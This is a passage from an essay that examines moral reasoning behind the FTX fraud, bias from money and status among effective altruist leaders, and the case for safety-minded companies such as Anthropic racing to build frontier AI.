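Sen and Williams asked where the two levels are supposed to exist. One person might use both at different times, which brings back the problem of the cool hour. Or an elite might know the utilitarian reasons for the rules while everyone else simply obeys them. Sen and Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. They doubted that many utilitarians would welcome it, and thought other people had no good reason to.

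The charge does not fit Hare, who treats the two levels as roles each person switches between, or Chappell and Yudkowsky, who publish their reasons. It does fit FTX, where Bankman-Fried publicly promised to keep a rule that, by Ellison's account, he privately thought had no good justification. If he had said so in public, few people would have left their savings with him. Someone who believes they have found an exception to a rule can therefore ask whether their plan would still work if the people who depend on the rule heard the reasoning. If it would not, they are probably taking advantage of those people's trust.

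### Constraints, virtue and moral uncertainty

Someone who believes in moral constraints avoids the instability, because they do not base the rule on its results. Sen and Williams describe the philosopher Robert Nozick's version, in which each person's rights limit what everybody else may do, and nobody may merge different people's rights into a total. Sen and Williams complain that individuals matter no more to a utilitarian than individual petrol tanks do to an analyst of national petrol consumption. The comparison fits Alameda, whose managers treated many people's savings as a single pool.

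An absolute rule against stealing forbids stealing even a dollar to save a city. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart objected to Nozick's system because it allowed no trade-offs between rights. 80,000 Hours reports that almost all ethicists reject absolute rules, and that most would permit killing one person to save 100,000. But a constraint with a threshold can be abused in the same way as prudence. If the threshold is that the benefits must be 1,000 times the harm, anyone who believes that $100 can save a trillion lives will easily think they have passed it. The further requirement that the thief be highly confident of the benefits is what protects the customers, and a prudent consequentialist requires that too.

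Moderate versions of consequentialism and rule-based morality often agree about what to do. Many people find this suspicious, because it seems too convenient that honesty should turn out to be right in every case that matters under a theory that gives it no value of its own. A consequentialist can reply that common-sense rules survived because they work, so we should expect the two views to agree.

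Virtue ethicists look at a person's character before they look at rules or results. MercatorNet's *Back to virtue?* draws this lesson from FTX, arguing that MacAskill and others failed to check Bankman-Fried for honesty, integrity, prudence and justice. In the article's view, Bankman-Fried used effective altruism as a disguise. It cites Peter Singer, whose work inspired the movement, who saw "no direct relationship" between the alleged crimes and the movement's ideas. If the disguise theory is right, FTX provides almost no evidence about consequentialism, but the point about character does not depend on that theory. Ellison's gradual slide is easier to describe as a change in her character than as a series of miscalculations. However, virtues give less definite guidance than rules. For example, a manager might sincerely think that loyalty to his staff required him to keep the company alive.

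A person also does not have to choose between these theories. In a survey of 931 professional philosophers cited by 80,000 Hours, 23.6% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, 25.9% towards deontology (theories built on duties and constraints) and 18.2% towards virtue ethics. MacAskill and Todd argue that, with experts this divided, nobody should be certain that only consequences matter. In a 2024 interview, MacAskill said he gave utilitarianism about a 3% chance of being correct.

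Take someone who is 80% confident in consequentialism and 20% confident in constraints. Suppose a theft would be worth +10 if consequentialism is true, and would be as bad as −100 if constraints are real:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

This calculation rules out the theft even though the thief thinks it would probably be right. But the −100 is invented, because philosophers have no agreed way to compare how bad an act is across theories. If the gain rises above 25, the calculation favours the theft, so very high stakes are a problem here too.

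### May Alameda borrow the deposits?

The table applies each view to Alameda's choice in June 2022 between taking customers' money without asking them and telling its lenders that it could not pay.

| View | Answer | Reason | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive consequentialism | Yes, if the manager's estimate favours it | Alameda survives, and the customers will probably get their money back | A gloomier estimate |
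| Prudent consequentialism (Hare, Chappell) | No | Such estimates are usually wrong, and exposure would ruin the causes the money was for | In theory, an extreme emergency with well-established benefits |
| Yudkowsky's rule for humans | No, even if it would help | People cannot trust their judgment when a scheme gives them money or power | Nothing the manager could work out at the time |
| Moral constraints | No, even if every dollar comes back | The money belongs to the customers | Their consent; for moderates, benefits of perhaps 100 or 1,000 times the harm |
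| Virtue ethics | No | An honest and just person does not deceive people who trust them | Hard to say in advance |
| Moral uncertainty | No | A fair chance of a serious wrong outweighs an ordinary gain | A very large gain, or near-certainty that only consequences matter |

Only the naive view permits it. The other views would all have led to defaulting on the lenders that month.

Changing the details shows how the two views differ. Suppose Alameda had returned the money within a week and nobody had noticed. A believer in constraints would say that Alameda still wronged its customers. A prudent consequentialist would say that the manager made a bad decision and got lucky, like a drunk driver who reaches home safely. Now suppose the customers had agreed to lend their deposits to Alameda for interest and had understood the terms. The believer in constraints would no longer object, but a consequentialist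 would still ask whether lending to a firm in Alameda's condition was likely to end well for anyone.

None of these theories solves the problem that people may commit fraud without recognising it as fraud. MacAskill (2024) collected points from his interviews in *Personal reflections on FTX*. In one of those interviews, he drew on *Why They Do It*, a book about white-collar criminals, to suggest that most fraudsters do not weigh costs against benefits, but fail to think of what they are doing as fraud. This does not fit Judge Kaplan's finding that Bankman-Fried knew he was committing a crime. But it may fit many people who work for someone like him and see only a loan, a credit line and a temporary shortage of cash.

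Somebody in that position could believe in an absolute constraint against theft and still make the transfer. A useful rule for them has to name the act and forbid sending any customer's money to Alameda, for any reason, on anyone's instructions. FTX's terms of service already prohibited this use of deposits, but its software let Alameda do it anyway.

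## How money and status bias judgments of impact

Many of the people best placed to judge whether Bankman-Fried was good for effective altruism ran organisations he funded. They wanted the answer to be yes, and that can bias even an honest person's judgment.

Motivated reasoning is psychologists' term for reaching the conclusion one wants while believing that one is following the evidence. Someone who stands to gain money or status from a project quickly accepts reassuring facts and looks hard for flaws in the rest, and so overestimates its impact. Comparing estimates with other people partly cancels ordinary errors, since some are too high and others too low, but it doesn't cancel this bias if everyone involved gains from the same project.

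Money and status can bias altruists even when they aren't trying to get rich, and the bias can be harder for them to detect. A banker who recommends the deal that pays his bonus knows which motive to check for. A charity director who defends her largest donor can examine her motives and find only a sincere concern for the people her charity helps. But her budget, reputation and dinner invitations also depend on the donor, and she may never notice them affecting her judgment.

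### The lawsuit experiments

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1979 study by the psychologists Messick and Sentis. They told people that one worker had received $25 for seven hours' work and asked how much another should get for ten. The average answer was $35.24 among people who imagined themselves as the ten-hour worker and $30.29 among those who imagined themselves as the seven-hour worker. Paying by the hour would give $35.71, but a more equal split is also defensible, and people leaned towards whichever answer suited them.

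Babcock and her colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in lawsuits. They paired 98 business students and randomly made one student in each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant in a $100,000 claim over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both students read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed what a judge had awarded after reading those pages, with money or course credit for a close guess. Then they had 30 minutes to settle, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal.

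The students had no stake in the case until the researchers gave them one. In the ordinary version of the experiment, plaintiffs guessed an award $21,783 higher on average than defendants did, a large gap given that the judge had awarded only $30,560. Nine of the 26 pairs never settled.

People seem to become biased while they read the evidence. In an earlier version of the experiment, students who learned their role before seeing the evidence settled less often than those who learned it afterwards. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* that people evaluate the information selectively.

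The other 23 pairs also had to list the weaknesses in their own case before they negotiated. The gap between their guesses was smaller, at $4,676, and only one pair failed to settle. In the team's previous research, telling people about the bias had no effect. Students who heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment that varied when people learned their roles. Pairs who knew their roles in advance again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and one statistical test favoured no effect at all. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication a success, partly because the students' slanted weighing of the legal arguments fully accounted for the effect that remained. The evidence that listing weaknesses helps comes from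 49 pairs, although similar exercises have reduced overconfidence in other experiments.

Experience and payment for accuracy don't reliably remove the bias. Stark and Milyavsky ran a similar exercise with 468 law students, and note that earlier research found self-serving judgments of fairness among practising lawyers too. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* reports experiments in which people connected to one side favoured it even when they had a clear incentive to be objective. Their private judgments matched their public ones, so they apparently believed what they said.

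None of this research involved charity leaders assessing a donor over several years. Leaders have more time to check their views than students with half an hour, but they also have far more to gain.

### Does doing good make people behave worse?

Another theory, called moral licensing, is that people behave worse after doing good, as if they had earned permission to. It would explain why a philanthropist might steal.

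In a 2001 experiment, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller asked people to choose one of five applicants for a job. For some participants the strongest applicant was a Black man, and for others all five were white men. Everyone then considered a second job, in a workplace hostile to Black people. Participants who had been able to pick a Black applicant for the first job expressed a stronger preference for a white person in the second than the others did. A version of the experiment with a female applicant gave a similar result.

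*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a repeat of the experiment with 932 Americans online. In the ethnicity version, the effect was close to zero, between 0.02 and 0.08 standard deviations. In the gender version, the effect was reversed, and people who had the chance to hire a woman were afterwards less inclined to prefer a man. Other teams have failed to confirm that buying green products makes people cheat, or that writing flatteringly about oneself makes people give less to charity.

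Early reviews of the field estimated the effect at about 0.3 standard deviations. But journals tend to publish positive results, and when researchers corrected for this, the estimate dropped to 0.18 by one method and to slightly below zero by another.

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* that the results conflict because the effect depends on whether anyone is watching. They compared 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for publication bias, they found an effect of 0.51 when participants knew that others could see them and −0.01 when nobody was watching. They attribute this to reputation, since observers judge a small lapse less harshly in someone who has visibly done good. They don't expect good deeds to lead to serious wrongdoing such as car theft. The studies may differ in other ways, so the comparison is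 suggestive rather than conclusive.

If they are right, licensing explains little about Bankman-Fried's conscience but may explain more about the people around him, who could have excused behaviour in a famous altruist that they would have questioned in an ordinary trader.

*Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010) reported that people who felt powerful condemned cheating more strongly than people who felt powerless, yet cheated more themselves. The hypocrisy reversed when people thought their power was illegitimate. In 2011 Stapel admitted inventing data in many of his studies. These results therefore need independent confirmation, though his admission doesn't prove them false. Of all this research, only the lawsuit experiments are worth relying on, and mainly for the direction of the bias.

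### What leaders heard about Alameda

Alameda began as an effective altruist project. Bankman-Fried started it in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, and they planned to donate half the profits. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, two wealthy donors in the movement provided the first money, one investing $6 million and the other lending cryptocurrency worth $110 million. Nearly all the early staff came from the movement.

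Within months, several of Bankman-Fried's colleagues wanted him out. Naia Bouscal, then a software engineer at Alameda, told TIME that the firm had no clear record of its trades and didn't know how much money it had. She said Bankman-Fried didn't separate the firm's own capital from the money it traded with: "It was all one pool." Colleagues also said that he had registered himself as sole owner after agreeing to hold 40%, and that he had inappropriate relationships with subordinates.

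In April 2018 four executives confronted Sam Bankman-Fried and offered to buy him out. In their planning document, they accused him of gross negligence and of misreporting numbers, and wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused, and the four resigned, along with roughly half of Alameda's 30 employees.

According to TIME's sources, Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky around this time, and at least three people warned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. The warnings covered Bankman-Fried's honesty as well as his management. Some leaders reportedly treated the matter as a typical startup squabble. In an email that TIME saw, someone who had raised the question of trust with MacAskill wrote that MacAskill had dismissed it as "rumor". Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) describes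 a discussion at the Centre for Effective Altruism, where Bankman-Fried sat on the board until 2019.

MacAskill gave a different account in 2024. He said he had heard about the dispute only afterwards, and he spoke of concerns about poor management and excessive risk. A forum post, *We need an independent investigation*, compares his account with TIME's and finds that they conflict on what he heard and when. Neither account is neutral, because TIME relied largely on anonymous sources, some of whom had lost a power struggle, and MacAskill was recalling events that reflected on him.

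The benefits of staying close to Bankman-Fried are easier to establish. In 2022 the Future Fund, which Beckstead ran, gave about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill, including $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" That August, Bankman-Fried hosted a dinner for MacAskill's new book at a restaurant where the menu cost $438 a head.

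One of MacAskill's former colleagues told TIME that the attraction was "greed for access to a bunch of money, but with a philosopher twist". "Greed" may be the wrong word, since the money went to charities. But a leader who cut ties with Bankman-Fried would have lost funding for work he believed could protect the future of humanity, and that funding was probably more tempting to a philosopher than a personal bonus.

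According to a *New Yorker* report cited in the forum post, someone warned a private online group of movement leaders in July 2022 that a government official was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime, and pointed out how much the movement's reputation depended on his. A member of the group remembered "surprisingly little engagement". MacAskill has said he doesn't recall seeing the warning.

### Ignoring warnings and knowing of the fraud

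None of the people who complained in 2018 and 2019 told TIME that they had reported a specific crime, and none foresaw a fraud on this scale. Prosecutors say the fraud began in 2019, so by their account nobody could have discovered a theft of FTX deposits in April 2018.

Shortly after the collapse, Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to examine its relationship with FTX. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. In December 2023, Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that they had found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew of the fraud. Halperin (2023), a former federal prosecutor who led the inquiry, noted that this fits the trial testimony of Ellison, Wang and Singh, who all said that only they and Bankman-Fried knew.

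This is good evidence that the leaders were not accomplices. It doesn't show how they interpreted the earlier complaints, because Effective Ventures published almost nothing beyond the main finding. The charity said that more detail could expose people who had spoken in confidence and waive its legal privileges. Those are ordinary reasons for a charity facing possible lawsuits, but without that detail, outsiders can't tell a reasonable misjudgment from a careless one.

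Rebecca Kagan, a former board member, resigned over this. She wrote that some leaders had warning signs about Bankman-Fried "that they ignored", promoted him as a good person anyway, and showed little interest in reform afterwards. The forum post makes a similar case for a public inquiry, although its author thinks it extremely unlikely that any leader knew of the fraud or should have foreseen it.

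Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of the American branch of Effective Ventures in 2023, argues against a further inquiry in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*. The Mintz investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees. He says people with sensitive information have little reason to talk to another investigator, and those who did would want anonymity, which would make the published findings too vague to restore trust. This is a fair objection to an inquiry into what individuals knew, but a weaker one to a short factual account of who received which warnings and what they did next.

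### Would anyone else have seen it?

The best defence of the leaders starts with hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. In experiments, people can reduce this bias by listing reasons why things might have turned out differently, and such reasons are easy to find for Alameda in 2018. Startup founders often fall out, and some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of old disputes at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Alameda then recovered, and large investment firms put money into FTX. If professionals with access to the company's executives missed the fraud, it is hard to see how charities receiving its donations could have caught it.

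In the comments under Kagan's resignation note, *Quick update on leaving the board of EV*, one member argues that rumour is a hopeless way to detect fraud, since nobody would trust a bank whose main safeguard was that its executives might hear gossip. He also thinks crime is common enough among very rich donors that some of those whom charities praise in future will turn out to be criminals too.

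Others reply that this was not gossip. Former colleagues had described specific dishonesty that they had seen for themselves. The question is how much weight that deserved, and it can be worked through with invented numbers. Suppose one rich cryptocurrency founder in twenty is a fraud, and a staff walkout over dishonesty is five times as likely at a fraudulent firm as at an honest one. Such a walkout raises the odds of fraud from 1 to 19 to 5 to 19, or a chance of about 21%. It would be wrong to call the founder a fraud on that evidence. But suppose his donations are worth 30 to the cause if he is honest, and embracing a fraud costs the cause 200:

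0.79 × 30 − 0.21 × 200 ≈ −18

Now suppose a leader who wants the money discounts the complaints, and decides that a walkout is only twice as likely at a fraudulent firm. The chance of fraud comes out at 9.5%:

0.905 × 30 − 0.095 × 200 ≈ +8

The leader's only mistake is in how seriously he took the witnesses, which is where the lawsuit experiments suggest bias enters. Every later step in his reasoning is correct.

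The same 21% chance of fraud would hardly trouble an investor. If a $100 investment returns $200 when the firm is honest and nothing when it isn't, the expected return is 0.79 × 200 = $158. A commenter on Kagan's note made this argument, adding that a founder who is willing to break the law may even attract investors, since he risks prison while they share the profits. For an investor, losing money to fraud is no worse than losing it to a bad product, but a charity may have to repay a fraudulent donor's money, and its reputation suffers along with the donor's. The investors' failure to detect the fraud therefore shows that it was hard to see, but not that the same level of checking was enough for charities.

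This supports a modest criticism. People in the movement could not reasonably have predicted the theft of billions, but they could have kept more distance from Bankman-Fried's money, stopped presenting him as a model, and declined to vouch for his character. The *New Yorker* article *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* takes much the same view. According to its summary, leaders could not have known FTX would collapse but had every incentive to ignore warnings.

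### Checks on donors and leaders

The researcher Carla Zoe Cremer, once an enthusiastic effective altruist, said on a podcast in May 2022 that the movement had "a great hunger for and blindness to power". Two months after FTX collapsed, Cremer (2023), in *How effective altruists ignored risk*, called for the movement to be humbler and more decentralised. Her criticism is mainly about institutions, and a commenter on Griffes (2023), *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk* reads her as denying that utilitarianism was the main cause of what Bankman-Fried did. On this view, a movement that lets a few donors and leaders make decisions unchecked is in danger whatever its philosophy.

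Like Cremer, the pseudonymous critic Sven Rone saw the problem early. In September 2022 Rone wrote that relying on very rich donors such as Bankman-Fried created conflicts of interest that the movement did not appear to recognise, and that a scandal around him would inevitably damage it. *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) opens with this passage. Both critics predicted that the movement would be badly placed to notice if something was wrong with a major donor, and would suffer for it, though neither predicted fraud.

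The facts about Effective Ventures mostly support these claims. By late 2022 it housed about a dozen projects, including 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Robinson puts their combined budget at over $100 million. It had no chief executive, so volunteer trustees made the executive decisions. MacAskill and Beckstead were both trustees while MacAskill advised the FTX Foundation and Beckstead ran it. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, later found a "lack of clarity" about which organisation the two men were acting for at any given time, according to Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse*. Some projects had spent money that the foundation had promised but not yet paid.

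Wenar's *Deaths of EA* (2024) is harsher, arguing that the philosophers captured the billionaires, who then captured the philosophers, and that the movement's founders have always struggled to escape accountability. The claim about capture is a reasonable description of what money and mutual flattery can do, but the public evidence is too thin to support the judgment about the founders' character.

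Cremer's proposals include protection for whistleblowers and a wider say over how the movement spends its money. One objection is that committees are slow, and that the movement's strength was its willingness to fund unusual ideas quickly. *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows*, a sympathetic forum post, accepts that funding would slow down but argues that good design can limit the delay and that FTX has made it worthwhile. Shared decisions about grants would not have revealed Alameda's borrowing, but they would have helped by giving some influence to people whose own projects did not depend on the outcome.

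### What has changed

Every member of Effective Ventures' British and American boards has left since FTX collapsed. The charity hired chief executives and lawyers, tightened its controls on spending, and rewrote its rules on whistleblowing and conflicts of interest. It now checks the background of anyone who gives or seems likely to give more than $50,000, keeps a list of people whose money it won't take, and gives more weight to a donor's character even where there is no sign of a crime. It is also breaking up into independent projects so that a bad donor to one can no longer endanger the others.

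Robinson concedes that these checks would probably not have exposed FTX. The screening service relies mainly on legal cases and reports of misconduct, so a fraudster nobody has caught will pass. He thinks exposing FTX would have taken an audit by financial experts. A commenter on Kagan's note suggests that charities could at least ask a large donor's company for independent assurance that customers' money is where it should be. The commenter points out that FTX's auditors explicitly gave no opinion on its internal controls over accounting in their 2021 reports.

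Attention to character fits the 2018 warnings better than the other changes do, because those warnings were about honesty. But it helps only if complaints reach the person making the decision. One early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement discouraged people from speaking up, especially if they hoped to work in it later. Stronger whistleblowing rules inside a charity do little for someone who works for its donor.

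Critics doubt the changes amount to reform. Robinson had presented the new boards as part of reform, but Kagan left because she thought reform was lacking. Robinson says other trustees left because of burnout, a misconduct claim, or conflicts of interest that kept them out of matters involving FTX. Oliver Habryka, a frequent critic of the movement's leadership, says he knows of nobody in a leading position who lost their job over FTX.

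Students who learned about self-serving bias still showed it, so a trustee who declares a conflict of interest and then votes has not solved much. The trustee has to leave the decision to somebody else. Effective Ventures recused MacAskill and Beckstead from all matters related to FTX, but only after the collapse.

Breaking up the charity also leaves the movement's money concentrated, since separate charities can share a donor. Most of the movement's organisations still depend on one funder, Coefficient Giving, whose main donor is Dustin Moskovitz. In 2024 one commenter on the forum post doubted that any of them had spent even $60,000 investigating him. There is no suggestion that he has done anything wrong.

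New donors are coming, since many staff at AI companies hold shares that have become very valuable. Fedorov's *The Quiet Rebuilding of Effective Altruism After FTX* describes a movement preparing to receive their money. Its charities will have to judge those donors and, in some cases, the companies their wealth comes from. The lawsuit experiments suggest an easy precaution, having someone write out the strongest case against a donor before the first gift arrives. The writer's job shouldn't depend on the money.

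## Building risky AI for the sake of safety

Effective altruist charities expect much of their future money to come from shares in Anthropic, whose founders started it because they thought AI was dangerous. They reasoned that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever cautious people do, so it should be people who take the danger seriously. On this view, cautious people should found, fund or join a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable models).

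The argument is older than Anthropic. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". That December they and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit. Five years later several senior researchers who doubted OpenAI's direction left to start Anthropic. Both times, people who were worried about the existing companies started another competitor.

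This is replaceability applied to a whole company, and invented numbers show what it depends on. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if a careless company reaches very powerful AI first, and 10% if a careful one does. If careful people stay out, the risk is 20%. If they start a company that has an even chance of getting there first, it falls:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%

But another competitor may make everyone hurry. If the extra pressure adds six points to the risk whoever wins, the careful company has made the world more dangerous:

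0.5 × 16% + 0.5 × 26% = 21%

Whether a safety-focused company reduces risk by building risky AI depends on how much more careful it is than its competitors, how likely it is to lead the field, and how much it speeds the others up. Nobody can measure any of these, and the people who estimate them usually work for the company or fund it.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

Karnofsky first tried to influence a frontier AI company from its board. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, which he then ran, announced that it would give OpenAI $30 million over three years. It argued that the money mattered less than the partnership, which gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board and a chance to shape its approach to safety and governance. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister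 Daniela. She later co-founded Anthropic with her brother, and Karnofsky now works there.

Patel later asked Karnofsky about the grant in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. In the same interview, Karnofsky described his job as finding ten things to do and having "nine of them fail embarrassingly", in the hope that one would succeed enough to make up for the rest. This approach is sensible when a failed project wastes only money. But a grant to an AI company can also do harm when the company prospers, as OpenAI did, if its success speeds up a race that Karnofsky thinks is much too fast.

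Defenders of the grant can argue, probably correctly, that OpenAI would have grown without it. The grant was roughly a fifth of the donations OpenAI says it received as a nonprofit, but Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. That leaves the board seat as the main argument for the grant. Karnofsky gave up the seat in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and was still there when the directors tried to use their power.

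### The board against the company

In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a limited profit. On paper, few companies had a stronger check on the profit motive, because the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and its directors had a duty to put OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity ahead of investors' interests.

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors, including Toner, dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had by then committed about $13 billion, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. The staff also had money at stake, since they would soon have a chance to sell shares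 at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

According to the staff's letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Even if they were right, the threat was empty, because if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have done the same work for an ordinary company and the nonprofit would have controlled very little. According to press reports, the directors also asked Dario Amodei to take over and merge OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined.

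Altman's dismissal is an imperfect test of whether a nonprofit board can control an AI company. The directors barely explained themselves and had no permanent successor ready. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about safety or the pace of development. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, so trust and safety are hard to separate here. A better-prepared board might have won over more of the staff, but any board would have faced employees who could leave together and an investor ready to hire them. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit owns about a quarter of it and still appoints the directors.

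### Anthropic moves to the frontier

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how Anthropic's strategy changed. Zarkesh worked there from October 2024 to the summer of 2026 and led an internal research infrastructure team. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do any capabilities work, which makes AI models more able. It then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually the company came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

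Other evidence fits this account. Anthropic held back a working version of Claude in 2022 until after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, but Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, recalls that by late that year the company was already pursuing dull uses such as automated customer support to earn revenue, raise more money, train bigger models and do more research. By October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin could point to a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

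The change is easiest to follow in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards as models became more capable, for example if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how Anthropic's commitment to pause weakened. The Centre for the Governance of AI published the analysis as their own views. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed it if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, has no commitment to pause.

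Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals did not match them. Under the new version, it promises more modest safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It has also replaced its commitment to protect its models from theft by governments with a recommendation to the whole industry.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for changing its policy. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Governments had done little, and some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for a company acting alone. In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible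 developers could take the lead. The old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could force a pause.

Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but later accepted much of it. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release models whose risks are unacceptable. A pause would have signalled to the world that the danger was serious, and publicly reporting high risk while carrying on will not have the same effect. Rivals that copied Anthropic's policy may also weaken theirs. But Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular risk reports that include models it uses only internally, which no other frontier AI company offered in a structured way.

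They compare three options Anthropic had when it could not meet its own standard: pausing and falling behind, keeping the promise but using the exception, or dropping the promise openly. They think the last was best, because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to play down the added risk, and they had never thought a pause likely. If they are right, Anthropic gave up little in February, but the promise had also been worth little to the people who believed it. Many had taken it as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

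Critics of prudent consequentialism predict this kind of change. Anthropic adopted a rule because it expected good results, then removed the rule when it expected better results without it. Anthropic made the change publicly, before the rule had forced a pause, whereas Bankman-Fried continued to promise that customers' deposits would be kept separate while he spent them.

### Zarkesh's argument

Zarkesh's letter is about what happens to well-meaning people who believe their company is the careful one. He does not doubt the motives of Anthropic's founders or staff.

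If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead is good for the world. Calvin criticised the company for remarks including its comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

It then becomes easier to justify concessions that protect the lead. In the example above, the careful company has an even chance of winning and the total risk is 15%. Suppose that dropping a safeguard raises the company's own risk from 10% to 12%, but raises its chance of winning to 75%:

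0.75 × 12% + 0.25 × 20% = 14%

The concession looks like an improvement, and a later one may look the same. But if the rival drops a safeguard too, the race is even again and both companies are less careful:

0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 22% = 17%

Zarkesh says he was gradually disturbed by how high the bar seemed for any decision that might let Anthropic fall behind. He cites the removal of the commitment to pause and Anthropic's reversal of a decision to end zero data retention, under which it does not store a customer's data.

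Zarkesh's last point is that Anthropic's reason for racing weakens the more it trusts OpenAI. If OpenAI is more careful than Anthropic believes, and its risk is 12% rather than 20%, Anthropic's presence lowers the total risk only from 12% to 11%. Anthropic then does net harm if it adds more than one percentage point of risk by speeding up the race. Zarkesh worries that this gives Anthropic an incentive to think poorly of its competitors. Individuals are also prone to motivated reasoning, because people who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work may do harm. Zarkesh recognised the extent of his own motivated reasoning only after he left.

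Zarkesh thinks this matters now because the companies are discussing how to slow down together. In November OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well they predict text, which frontier companies normally guard closely. He calls this "a true olive branch" because it could help set a shared pace, though he notes that OpenAI may be favouring a measure that suits it. Every possible scheme has flaws, so a company that distrusts its rivals can always find a reasonable objection.

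The letter is one person's account, and it does not measure how much Anthropic has sped up the race. Someone who has resigned also has reasons to think resigning was right. The point about trust is harder to dismiss, because it follows from Anthropic's own justification rather than Zarkesh's memory. Still, Anthropic could be right that its rivals are reckless even if it has an incentive to think so.

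### The case for staying in the race

Karnofsky believes most of the companies in the AI race want to race, because they do not believe in the risks or do not mind them. He thinks that if Anthropic announced it was slowing down, its rivals would say "This is awesome!" and find it easier to hire ambitious researchers. He told Wiblin in July 2025 that joining the race would be wrong, in the way that littering is wrong, if the companies all wanted to slow down and kept going only because the others did. He thinks people who imagine the race this way misunderstand it.

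He also considered what would happen if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies. He thinks progress would slow a little, which he would welcome because he rates humanity's handling of AI at close to zero out of ten. But the people left building AI would be the ones who worry least, so he expects the overall effect to be bad.

If Karnofsky is right that rivals are already going as fast as they can, Anthropic adds little of the extra pressure counted in the arithmetic above, and nearly all of its greater care is a gain. Zarkesh's sequence of concessions would also lose much of its force, because the other companies were going to cut those corners anyway.

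Karnofsky also argues that a frontier company can do things an outside group cannot. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, attract staff by acting responsibly, which forces competitors to improve, and gather evidence about what the most capable models can do. He compares this with Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. Campaigners it funded asked food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs, and many agreed because the change was cheap and protests brought bad publicity. He guessed that companies had kept at least half of those pledges, and said the aim was to improve the situation, even if it still wasn't good.

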